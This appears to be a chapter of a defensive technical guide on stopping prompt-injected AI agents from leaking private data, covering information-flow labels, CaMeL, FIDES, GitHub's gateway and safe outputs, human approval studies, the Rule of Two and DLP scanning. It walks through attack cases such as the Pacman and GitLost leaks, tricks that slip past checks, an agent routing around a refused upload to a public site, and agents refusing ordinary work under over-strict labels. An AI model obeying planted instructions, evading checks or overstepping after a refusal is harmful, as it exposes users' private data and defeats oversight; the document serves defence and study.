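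Some systems fix the agent's secrecy label before the task starts. Others start with an empty label and add tags as the agent reads, which is what Ruth needs. The table shows how the secrecy rule for writing applies to her agent.

| What the agent has read | Agent's secrecy tags | Comment on the public issue (no tags) | Note in the price-plan repository (tag "prices") |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public issue | None | Allowed | Allowed |
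| The issue and the price plans | "prices" | Blocked | Allowed |
| The issue, the price plans and the hiring plan | "prices", "hiring" | Blocked | Blocked |

Once the agent has read the price plans, the program blocks the public comment because the issue's label is empty and so lacks the tag "prices". The program doesn't check the comment's text or use the model's reasons, so it would block the comment even if an attacker got the model to translate the prices or describe them in a riddle. The rule would also have blocked the public comment in GitLost. But it also blocks a comment that only thanks the customer, because the program can't detect whether the model used the price plans to write it.

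The integrity rule for writing would not stop this leak. Reading a stranger's issue leaves the agent with little integrity, but the rule still lets it post a comment because it restricts writing only to more sensitive places, such as a project's main code. The integrity rule for reading could have prevented the attack earlier by keeping the stranger's issue from the agent.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that directly list who may read the data. When an agent combines two items, the new label lists only the people who may read both. The agent may send the result if everyone who can read the destination is on that list. This amounts to checking the safe-write condition at a single moment.

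### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
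3. If a step needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a reading model, which has no tools and returns only the information requested, such as a client's name.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool checks these records and allows or denies the call.

In the Pacman attack, CaMeL's planning model would not have seen the stranger's issue, so the planted text could not have added the step of opening private repositories.

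Some tasks require the agent to read private data, as when an engineer traces a public bug in a private product. Planted text could then cause the reading model to put private details in its draft reply. This would not change the plan, but the draft's label would still list only the people allowed to read the private repository, so a policy could stop the agent from posting it publicly.

The reading model can also return a false value. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent looks for Bob's email address in a channel's messages and sends him a note. Someone who can post in that channel might get the reading model to return a different address. A policy can refuse any recipient that came from an untrusted source, but it would also refuse Bob's real address if the agent found it there.

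*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) considers CaMeL well suited to companies that can't retrain the models they use, because it works without access to a model's internals. CaMeL also offers finer control than a sandbox. If a sandbox allows email, a hijacked agent can send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from. The paper criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

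CaMeL suits tasks that the planning model can lay out beforehand. A plan can contain branches, such as one for bug reports and one for questions, but an instruction to "address the open issues" could require almost any action.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) lets the model choose its next step after each tool result, as an ordinary agent does. To keep the model's input trusted for as long as possible, FIDES hides some results from it. If a tool returns an email whose body is less trusted than anything the model has read so far, FIDES stores the body in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still tell a tool to forward the email, because the software fills in the text afterwards.

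To learn something about the hidden text, the agent can ask an isolated model a question and restrict the form of the answer. For example, it might ask whether an email requests a meeting and accept only yes or no. An instruction planted in the email could make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry a new instruction to the agent. The agent can also read the variable's contents directly, but everything it does afterwards carries the variable's label.

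FIDES can check two policies before a tool call. One allows consequential actions only if no untrusted text influenced them. The other allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows how many injections succeeded and, from separate runs without attacks, the share of tasks completed.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
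|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with labels and policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of the tasks, FIDES 50%, and the basic agent with policies 42%. Hiding text in variables therefore recovered only a small part of the drop caused by the policies. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Some of the remaining failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies forbid.

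The zero differs from the success rates that AI developers publish for their models, because rewording an attack doesn't change a label. But it depends on the labels being right. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a real company can't know in advance where an attacker will write. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks still succeeded against FIDES. The researchers excluded cases in which a policy had blocked or permitted the action, and attacks that only altered text.

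The policies also don't cover what an attacker might infer about private data from seeing which actions an agent takes and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would rule out almost any public write after a private read. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that the resulting guarantee is weakest where an attacker can encode data in the agent's choice of actions, since this can leak data efficiently.

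### Successors in 2026

Agents increasingly keep information between tasks, so planted text can take effect long after an agent reads it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday, using an account number that an attacker supplied. SPA stores saved results with their labels and shows later planners only a description of each result. For each request, it writes a complete plan, checks the labels throughout, and runs nothing if the check fails.

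On AgentDojo, SPA reduced successful attacks to zero, but its label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version with several linked requests, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to the integrity checks, which reject plans that pass untrusted tool results to more sensitive actions.

This suggests that a company mainly worried about leaks could enforce only the secrecy rule. Planted text could still mislead the agent, but Costa and colleagues point out that the rule limits the harm by blocking forbidden flows of data. The FIDES results for travel support this. Many of the travel tools could run after the agent had read untrusted text, as long as no data went to the wrong readers, and the policies didn't lower the basic agent's score. The rule would probably hinder a support desk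 more, because its agents regularly use internal records to answer outsiders.

Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL with a similar check before the plan runs. Their program, CaMeLoT, tests every path through the plan against rules such as never messaging an untrusted recipient. If a plan fails, CaMeLoT returns the reason to the planning model so that it can repair the plan. SPA withholds this feedback so that its planner can't keep revising an unsafe plan until a version passes. CaMeLoT still checks who may read the data only at the tool call, when the actual values are known.

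*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes CaMeL's split between models. A model that has read untrusted text keeps its tools, but its labels determine which calls it may make.

### GitHub's integrity filtering

GitHub uses information-flow control in Agentic Workflows. A gateway, which runs in a separate container from the agent (GitHub, March 2026), intercepts the agent's requests to GitHub and removes untrusted items from the results before the model receives them. It logs each removed item's author and the reason for its removal.

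A guard is software that labels one service's data, using rules specific to that service. GitHub's guard can determine, for example, that a comment's author is a collaborator or that a commit is part of the main branch. A separate component, the reference monitor, compares the labels and allows, blocks or filters the request without interpreting the tags. To add a service such as Jira, developers would write a new guard and leave the monitor unchanged.

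GitHub's reference documentation lists five trust levels.

| Level | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| Approved | Content by owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content by contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Content by people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Content by users the maintainers have blocked |

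By default, the gateway requires the "approved" level in public repositories and applies no filter in private ones. GitHub recommends that maintainers choose "unapproved" for workflows that sort community issues, so an attacker who first gets a small correction accepted could probably reach the agent in such a workflow.

Some content can get more trust than it deserves. If a company's help desk copies customers' messages into a private repository, those messages count as approved no matter who wrote them. If maintainers have turned on emoji endorsements, a maintainer's heart or thumbs-up promotes an item to "approved" by default. The issue in the Pacman attack praised the owner's work, and if the owner had reacted with a heart, the agent would have been able to see it.

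All this restricts what the agent reads. When GitHub Next described the system in 2026, the system tracked secrecy but did not yet enforce it. GitHub Next planned to add enforcement so that, for example, an agent that has read a private Slack channel could not write the channel's contents in a public issue.

GitHub has since moved towards enforcement. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the gateway's instructions from 28 April, describes a policy under which an output channel accepts writes only from agents with matching secrecy tags. However, the accepted tags come from the repositories the agent may read, so an agent with access to a private repository gets a channel that accepts that repository's tag, regardless of who can see the resulting comment. If the maintainer allows all repositories, which is the default, the channel accepts every tag. The workflow in Noma's test had no published limit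 on repositories, so this check would probably have let its comment through.

Version 1.14.0 of GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, from May, lists ten tests for these policies, all of which concern integrity. But by 12 July the specification included the default protections against moving private data to public places, so GitHub Next's description is probably out of date for newer versions. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the protections. Even if they work, they may not cover moving data between two private repositories with different readers, such as from Ruth's price plans to a repository that Daniel can open.

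### One private read can restrict the whole session

An agent that works all day may read from dozens of sources. If its label gains a tag from each, the agent soon can't write anywhere useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. A company whose agent keeps refusing ordinary work is likely to switch the labels off.

Hiding data in variables helps when the agent only has to pass the data on, but it helps less when the agent's next step depends on the data's contents. Costa and colleagues found that this was the case for 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks but over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks.

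Costa and colleagues describe a method for making labels more precise. It identifies which messages influenced a model's answer, generates the answer again from those messages alone, and gives the new answer only those messages' labels. Ruth's agent could then thank the customer after reading the price plans, because the new answer would not depend on the plans.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes "soft" labels that estimate how much information about each source an output contains. These would allow more writes, but the amount of information is a poor measure of harm, since a few digits are enough to leak someone's salary.

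### Somebody has to approve releases

The secrecy rule would block Ruth's promise of a fix in the next release, because the promise draws on a private schedule. The system therefore needs a way to make exceptions that a hijacked agent can't use.

FIDES can be set to allow an exception when no untrusted text has influenced the agent, on the assumption that the user intended the release. Ruth could then have an agent announce the fix on the company's website, but not answer the customer's issue after reading it, since a stranger wrote the issue.

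Restricting an answer can also make it safer to publish. An isolated model could read the schedule and answer only yes or no when asked whether the next release includes the fix, and a policy could allow the agent to publish that answer. The operator would need to limit the number of questions, because an attacker could combine the answers to learn more.

FLOWSEAL, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), uses a model to judge whether text may be released. Ordinary code lists the protected records the agent has seen and classifies the destination. The checking model compares the outgoing text with all of those records and returns only "safe" or "blocked", because an explanation might reveal protected information. Having the records lets it look for paraphrases and coded references that a search for passwords would miss. This approach could let Ruth's agent thank a customer,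 but it is less certain than comparing sets because the model's judgement can be wrong.

### Every service needs correct labels

Comparing labels is reliable only if the labels are correct. To label a Notion page correctly, a guard has to find everyone who can read it, including guests and anyone with a public link. If it overlooks the link, it will treat a public page as internal and let the agent write private data there.

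Companies have to write and maintain this software for each service. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's security also depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. GitHub's design reduces the work, because the monitor applies the same rules to every service and only the guards differ. An operator can also treat unlabelled data as secret and unlabelled destinations as public. The agent would then refuse too much at first, but a missing label would not cause a leak.

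FIDES normally treats the user's messages as public. If a manager pastes a salary list into the chat and asks for a summary, the list starts with no restriction on who may read it unless somebody sets a different label.

Writes can also bypass the checks. A gateway that checks only connector calls would have missed most of the PixelLeak uploads, which agents made through a command-line program. GitHub's gateway can also run as a proxy that checks calls from its command-line program, but its developers have to match each kind of request to the guard's rules. The April version covered about 25 URL patterns and some other queries.

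### Readers can change after the check

The program compares labels only when the agent writes. When Daniel later joins the repository where Ruth's agent saved its notes on the price plans, the agent isn't running and nothing repeats the comparison.

If labels stayed with the artifact, services could check them later. When Ruth invited Daniel, GitHub could check the label on the notes and warn her that he isn't allowed to see the prices. SPA keeps labels on the results an agent stores for its own later use, but Notion or Slack would have to store and check labels for everything an agent writes there. The label would also have to stay with the text when someone copied it by hand.

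Stored labels can also go out of date. If an employee leaves the finance team, an old label may still list them as a permitted reader of the price plans. The software would have to check the source's current permissions before each write, and it would need another rule for deleted sources.

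## Staged writes, human approval and narrower sessions

Labels depend on software that can find out who can read each source and destination, and few services offer this yet. An operator can reduce leaks without labelling data by checking each write before it goes out or by limiting what each session can combine.

### How GitHub stages writes

In a staged write, the agent only proposes a write, and a separate process checks it and carries it out. GitHub's Agentic Workflows do this through a feature called safe outputs. Suppose Ruth's company uses a workflow to answer bug reports about its public library:

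1. The agent reads the report and the code with read-only access. To reply, it calls a tool that stores the proposed comment instead of posting it.
2. Once the agent has finished, a threat-detection job has an AI model examine the proposal.
3. If the proposal passes, another job, which has permission to write, applies the maintainer's limits, cleans up the text and posts the comment.

The agent never holds a credential that can write. A gateway outside the agent's container keeps the token for reading GitHub (GitHub, March 2026). Users have reported opening public issues with tokens that were supposed to be read-only, and keeping the token out of a hijacked agent's reach prevents it from trying this.

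GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists a limit for each kind of write. By default, a run can post one comment, open one issue, propose one pull request and add up to ten review comments to lines of code. The software also removes recognisable passwords and keys, invisible control characters, and links to domains that the maintainer hasn't allowed. Filtering links blocks leaks like EchoLeak, which sent data out in the address of an image.

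| Check | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed kinds of write | A pull request from a workflow that may only comment | Private text in a comment |
| Number of writes | Hundreds of unwanted issues | One long issue |
| Removal of secrets | Keys and passwords in a known format | Salaries, prices and project names |
| Link filtering | Data in the address of an outside image or page | Data in the text itself |

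Limiting the number of writes does little to limit how much data an agent can leak. The body of one issue can hold 65,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 words. By default, the agent can also attach ten text files of up to one megabyte each. The private file in GitLost took up only a few lines of a single permitted comment.

If a workflow's author lists no safe outputs, GitHub lets the agent open one issue per run by default. In a public repository, anyone can read that issue. An author who wants the agent to publish nothing has to turn this default off.

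### What the threat-detection model looks for

GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that the model checks the output for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets such as passwords or keys, and malicious code changes. GitHub blocks all the writes if the model finds any of these. It also blocks them if the check itself crashes, so an attacker can't get writes through by crashing it.

None of the three questions covers a paragraph of private prose. Maintainers can add their own instructions, such as to look for customers' names, but the model works from the workflow's instructions and the agent's output. GitHub doesn't list the files the agent has read among the model's inputs. A sentence about a price rise in March looks the same whether the agent took it from a public announcement or from Ruth's private plans. FLOWSEAL's checking model has an advantage because it receives the protected records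 for comparison.

By default, the same model runs the agent and does the checking. If the agent accepts a planted request as legitimate, the checker may accept the resulting answer too. Maintainers can choose a different model for the check or add their own scanning software.

Fixing the destination in advance does more to prevent leaks of prose. GitHub's safe outputs can also write to the task trackers Linear and Jira. For Linear, the workflow's author chooses which issue receives the comments and the agent can't change it, so the author can check who reads that issue before the workflow runs. For Jira, the agent supplies the issue's identifier, so planted text could make it comment on an issue that the attacker opened.

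### Direct writes and custom jobs

Safe outputs protect only the writes that pass through them. In November 2026, InfoQ reported two exceptions, direct write permissions and custom jobs, which GitHub calls "separate trust boundaries".

If an author gives the agent's own job write permission, the agent can post while it is still running, and the limits on safe outputs don't apply. An author can also add a custom job that does something else with the agent's output, such as sending a summary to a chat channel. Custom jobs don't inherit all the protections, so the author has to add any missing checks.

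To confirm that every write in a workflow passes through the safe outputs listed at the top, a reviewer also has to read the permissions and jobs in the compiled file, which is the version that GitHub runs.

### What an approver needs to see

Maintainers can make the job that posts the comment wait until a designated human reviewer approves it. GitHub's infrastructure enforces the wait, so a hijacked agent can't skip it. The reviewer sees only proposals that have passed threat detection.

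Approval prevents a leak only if the reviewer can recognise one. For Ruth's public comment, the reviewer needs to see:

- the full text, including anything that would normally be off the screen
- the destination and its readers, in this case "public issue, visible to everyone"
- the private sources the agent read before writing, such as the price plans.

In the WhatsApp attack, the approval window hid most of the message, and most approval windows don't show the private sources at all. The software must also hold the write until the reviewer answers. Notion AI saved its edit before the reviewer had answered. If the reviewer approves, the software must send exactly the text the reviewer saw.

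Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much this information helps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted note gets the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

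Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers divided them into four groups, each with a different approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
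| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence on where the data came from and where it would go | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The added sentence probably helped too, but the difference between the last two groups is small enough to be due to chance. When the data had passed through several files on its way out, the sentence made no difference, and people in both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

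Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were in an unusually good position to catch them, because they had only 12 decisions to make and half of the requests were violations. An employee who has already approved 200 harmless comments has much less reason to read the next one closely.

A reviewer may also want to correct a comment instead of refusing it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, as an example of software that allows this. Ruth could then delete a sentence about prices and still thank the customer.

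### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures on it for Claude Code.

Users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

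Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working on an exercise, not their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also replacing human review with an automatic check, so it had a reason to publish unflattering results about human review. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline over a session, because the early prompts came in the same setting.

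Research on other agents also suggests that people often approve actions without judging them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A company that takes repeated approvals as a sign of trust may remove a check its staff never properly used.

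Permanent approval can also cover more than the user had in mind. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains of having to confirm every change ChatGPT makes to the properties of Notion pages, such as a task's status. The user always approves these changes and wants to allow them permanently. But permission to edit any property would include the "assignee" field, and in some databases, assigning a page to someone lets them read it.

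An agent whose request is refused may look for another way to finish the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that this is often useful but can feel like overreach when the user objected to the purpose of the action. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to put the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it. If a company requires approval for comments but not for new repositories, its agent may create a repository instead.

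People pay attention when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. So it makes sense to ask for approval only when a write would give private data new readers. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* works roughly this way. He lets the automatic check handle all his coding, but he reads every review the agent writes of a colleague's pull request.

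### Current defaults

The major agents now differ in who checks an action when the user hasn't changed any settings.

| Agent | Default | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans | An automatic check approves or blocks each action | Manual approval, or no checks |
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Low-risk actions run without asking, while sensitive ones may need approval | Always ask, or allow only reading; some apps can also run every supported action |
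| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | The agent works without network access in a restricted area and asks the user before going beyond it | A second agent reviews the requests, or the agent never asks |

The ChatGPT defaults come from OpenAI's help pages, and the Codex defaults come from the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A ChatGPT user who gets an approval request can allow the action once or, in some cases, always (OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*).

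GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a similar automatic check that lets clearly safe actions proceed and sends the rest to the user. Users have to select it unless an administrator has made it the default (GitHub, 2026).

Claude Code's default changed on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps on these plans. Many users of these apps now rely on an automatic check instead of the confirmation prompts that could have stopped the Pacman leak.

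That check has one advantage over the old prompts, which is that it always looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent pushes code or opens a pull request. This is close to what an approver would need to know.

In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, wrote attacks designed to get past the check, including some that stole data. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it still missed 7% of these attacks.

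In another test, which Anthropic commissioned, all 720 injection attempts against three Claude models failed with the check on. That result is little evidence that the check works, because the models themselves resisted nearly every attack even with all checks off (the success rate was only 0.09%).

### One repository per session

A session can also be set up so that a leak has nothing to carry or nowhere to go. To enforce the one-repository rule that Invariant Labs suggested, a program compares the repository's name and owner in each call with those in earlier calls, and blocks the call if they differ. In the Pacman attack, the rule would have worked like this:

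| Call | Repository | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List the open issues | Pacman (public) | Allowed |
| Read the stranger's issue | Pacman (public) | Allowed |
| Read the README | Jupiter Star (private) | Blocked |
| Open a pull request | Pacman (public) | Allowed, but the agent has nothing private to put in it |

The program stops the attack before any private text reaches the model, and it doesn't need to detect the planted instructions or check which repository is public. If the owner had instead started the session in Jupiter Star, the same rule would have blocked the call to list Pacman's issues, and the agent would never have read the attacker's text.

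Some calls don't name a repository, such as a search across all the owner's repositories. Even the repository names in the results can be private, as Jupiter Star's was. An operator has to block such searches or restrict them to the session's repository. The rule covers only GitHub, so it wouldn't stop the agent from copying an email into a Pacman pull request.

The rule makes any task that spans repositories impossible in one session, even a harmless one. An agent can't compare two public libraries, update the same component in ten private projects, or trace a public bug in a private product.

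A program that blocked only public writes after a private read would allow most of these tasks, but it wouldn't keep one private repository's data from reaching the readers of another.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) introduced the rule that Microsoft recommends for AI workflows, and applies it to agents in general. Under the rule, until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, a session should combine at most two of three properties: untrustworthy input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule also covers changes that nobody outside can see.

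Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's email and writes replies. Each way of satisfying the rule costs it something.

| What the operator restricts | How the assistant works | What it can't do unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Answer a new customer |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Use anything from earlier correspondence |
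| Outgoing messages | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Reply to a stranger |

The rule therefore excludes an unattended support agent that reads strangers' messages, looks up customer records and sends the answers. Meta accepts that some popular uses won't fit the rule, particularly background tasks where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

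An agent may change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, it first browses the web without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Ruth's agent could likewise answer the public issue first and read the price plans afterwards. This gives her much of the benefit of labels, but she has to know the order of the work in advance.

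The rule's protection depends on how the operator defines "trusted". If the definition includes every customer, the rule has the same gap as a list of allowed recipients.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected to Meta's treating an agent without private data as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things can still do harm. It can also prepare a leak for another agent to complete. Suppose one agent summarises web pages in a team wiki, and a second reads the wiki and the customer database and publishes a newsletter. Both satisfy Meta's rule if the company treats its wiki as trusted. But an attacker's web page could get the first agent to write instructions into the wiki, and the second could follow them and publish customer data in the newsletter.

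### Whether this is enough for most users

Many people could accept these limits without losing much. Someone who uses an agent to fix bugs in one private project rarely needs it to read strangers' text or post in public. If they limit the session to that repository and read each comment meant for outsiders before it is posted, few of the published attacks would work on them. The one-repository rule would have stopped both the Pacman leak and GitLost, and an attacker can't weaken it with better wording. The newest models also refuse most injections, so an attacker would have to get past the model and then find something worth stealing within one repository. None of these limits require new software from GitHub, Slack or Notion.

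One objection to these measures is that some organizations can't accept the limits. A support desk has to answer strangers' messages using private records, and it often has too many tickets for staff to check every reply carefully. For such a company, the measures mainly reduce how much an attacker gets, from every repository to one or from a whole customer list to a single ticket. That reduction is worthwhile, but one permitted reply can still reveal an internal note from the same ticket.

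Agents can also leak data by mistake, without being hijacked. In the PixelLeak cases, agents had private data and could publish it, but no attacker had planted anything in what they read. The Rule of Two allows that combination, and Meta warns that the rule isn't meant to prevent agents' mistakes.

These measures are probably enough for a user who seldom has to approve anything and whose agent works in one place for one group of readers. They are weakest for unattended agents that use private records to answer outsiders. Operators of those agents can make leaks smaller and rarer, but some private text could still end up in a reply that passes every check.

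## Scanning and logging what agents write

Many companies already run data loss prevention (DLP) software, which scans outgoing emails, files and messages for sensitive content. They can also use it to scan what an agent writes, even when they don't know who can read the destination. But the software has to detect private data from the content alone. If it misses a leak, the company depends on its logs to find out what happened.

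### How DLP recognises sensitive content

DLP software uses four main methods.

| Method | What the software looks for | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Known patterns | Text in a fixed format | An access key with a provider's usual prefix |
| Document fingerprints | The wording of a particular form | A completed copy of the company's patent form |
| Sensitivity labels | A tag that a person or program has attached to a file | A spreadsheet labelled "Confidential" |
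| Trained classifiers | Resemblance to examples from training | A contract that the software has never seen |

Patterns work best for data with a strict format. GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026) distinguishes provider secrets, which are issued by a particular service such as Amazon's cloud, from generic secrets, which aren't tied to any provider. Provider secrets often have a recognisable prefix or length. Passwords are much harder to find because they can be almost any string.

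To make a fingerprint, a company gives the software a blank form, and the software stores a compact representation of its wording. Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting* explains that the software can then recognise the form even after someone has filled it in. According to Microsoft, fingerprinting doesn't detect password-protected files, files that contain only images, files larger than 4 MB, or documents that lack some of the original form's text. An agent's summary would nearly always lack some of that text.

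Suppose Ruth's agent reads the price plans and tells a customer in a public issue to renew before March because prices will rise by 8%. The sentence contains no credential, doesn't repeat the wording of any form and has no label. A classifier trained on price lists might flag a table of prices, but it would probably miss this advice. The salary and the moving plans in the Pacman pull request would be just as hard to catch.

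A hijacked agent can also disguise what it writes. In Microsoft's test of Claude Code GitHub Action, slightly changing a key got it past GitHub's scanner.

Scanners that read only text also miss images, such as the PixelLeak screenshots. Microsoft's DLP software can now extract text from images inside Office documents and PDFs, but this feature is off until an administrator enables it, according to a Microsoft notice (2026).

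### GitHub's scanning for credentials

In August 2025, GitHub added scanning to the version of its connector that it hosts. If the scan finds a credential in a call to a public repository, GitHub blocks the call by default. The agent receives an explanation and a link that lets the user allow the call anyway.

*Secret Breach Prevention in Software Issue Reports* (2024) tested methods for finding credentials in GitHub issues, where agents often write. The researchers collected 54,148 examples from public issues and confirmed by hand that 5,881 were real secrets. Methods that look for patterns and random-looking strings found most of the secrets but also raised many false alarms. Small language models that considered the surrounding text did much better, scoring 92.7% on F1, a measure that combines the share of secrets found with the share of alerts that are correct.

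Such scores can be too optimistic. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) found duplicates in a widely used benchmark for secret detectors. If copies of the same example appear in both the training and test data, a model can score well by memorizing it.

In October 2026, GitHub introduced a detection model of its own. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code*, describes how it works:

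1. A pattern search finds strings that look like passwords or keys.
2. A small language model, based on ModernBERT, examines each string along with its file path, variable names and surrounding text.
3. The model estimates how likely the string is to be a real secret.
4. If the score is high enough, GitHub can raise an alert or block the developer's upload.

To avoid the problem with duplicates, GitHub grouped related examples before dividing them between training and testing. The table shows GitHub's published results.

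| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time for a scan after code is uploaded | 86% lower than with the previous large language model |
| Cost of running the model | More than 98% lower |
| Time to assess a batch of possible secrets | Under 2 milliseconds |
| "Weighted acceptance" of alerts | 11.5% higher |

The acceptance figure comes from *GitHub's model for secret detection* (Ozturkler and Fu, 2026) and presumably reflects how often developers treat an alert as genuine. It compares the new model with the old one, so it doesn't show what share of secrets the new model misses.

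In June, GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reported that checking how code used a suspected secret removed 75.76% of the alerts that customers had confirmed were false. GitHub says detection remained strong but gives no figure for how many real secrets the check wrongly dismissed.

The new model is fast enough for GitHub to use in push protection, which scans code while the developer waits and can block the upload. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*, reports that push protection had been stopping about 30% of newly detected secrets before they entered a repository's history. GitHub found the rest only after they were exposed. GitHub expects the new model to more than double the number of secrets that push protection can stop.

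These improvements may not apply to an agent's comments. GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) lists alerts, push protection and Copilot's security reviews as uses of the model, but not the connector's tool calls, so an agent might still be able to post a password with no recognisable format.

### Microsoft Purview's controls for agents

Purview is Microsoft's set of tools for protecting data and meeting legal requirements. It works with Agent 365, a system for managing agents. Microsoft (2026) says organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by November.

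In November 2025, Microsoft said that agents working on their own could now "inherit the same protections and organizational policies as users". But an administrator has to add each agent, or a group that contains it, to a DLP policy. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* warns that policies written only for users and groups "silently exclude" agents. An excluded agent's activity doesn't appear in the DLP reports either, so a report with no incidents may only mean that no policy covered the agent.

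What Purview can block depends on how the company built the agent.

| Type of agent | What DLP can block | Labels on new content |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 365 | Sensitive content passing between agents and people in Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and email | The content doesn't inherit a label |
| Copilot Studio | The agent's use of SharePoint content with a chosen label, and sensitive data in the user's input | Word and PowerPoint files inherit the highest-priority label from their sources |

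Microsoft lists tool calls among the Agent 365 interactions it records, but not among those that DLP can block. DLP therefore appears unable to block a comment posted through GitHub's connector.

An Agent 365 agent isn't notified when DLP blocks its message, and may continue as if the message had arrived. Microsoft tells the agent's owner to monitor the alerts and work out how the block affects later steps. The lack of notification can disrupt a task, but it also helps security, because the agent has no reason to look for another way to send the message.

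The labels are less useful for content the agent writes itself. If an Agent 365 agent summarises a file labelled "Confidential", the summary starts without a label, so a policy that checks for that label won't stop the summary. An information-flow system would pass the file's label on to the summary.

Copilot Studio's controls mainly limit what reaches the agent. According to Microsoft, a policy can stop an agent from processing SharePoint files with a given label if the agent uses SharePoint as a knowledge source. This prevents the agent from leaking those files, but also from using them in legitimate answers. In March 2026, Microsoft described another check that blocks sensitive data in a user's input before the agent starts. That check would probably not have stopped ShareLeak, because the agent looked up the customer data after it started.

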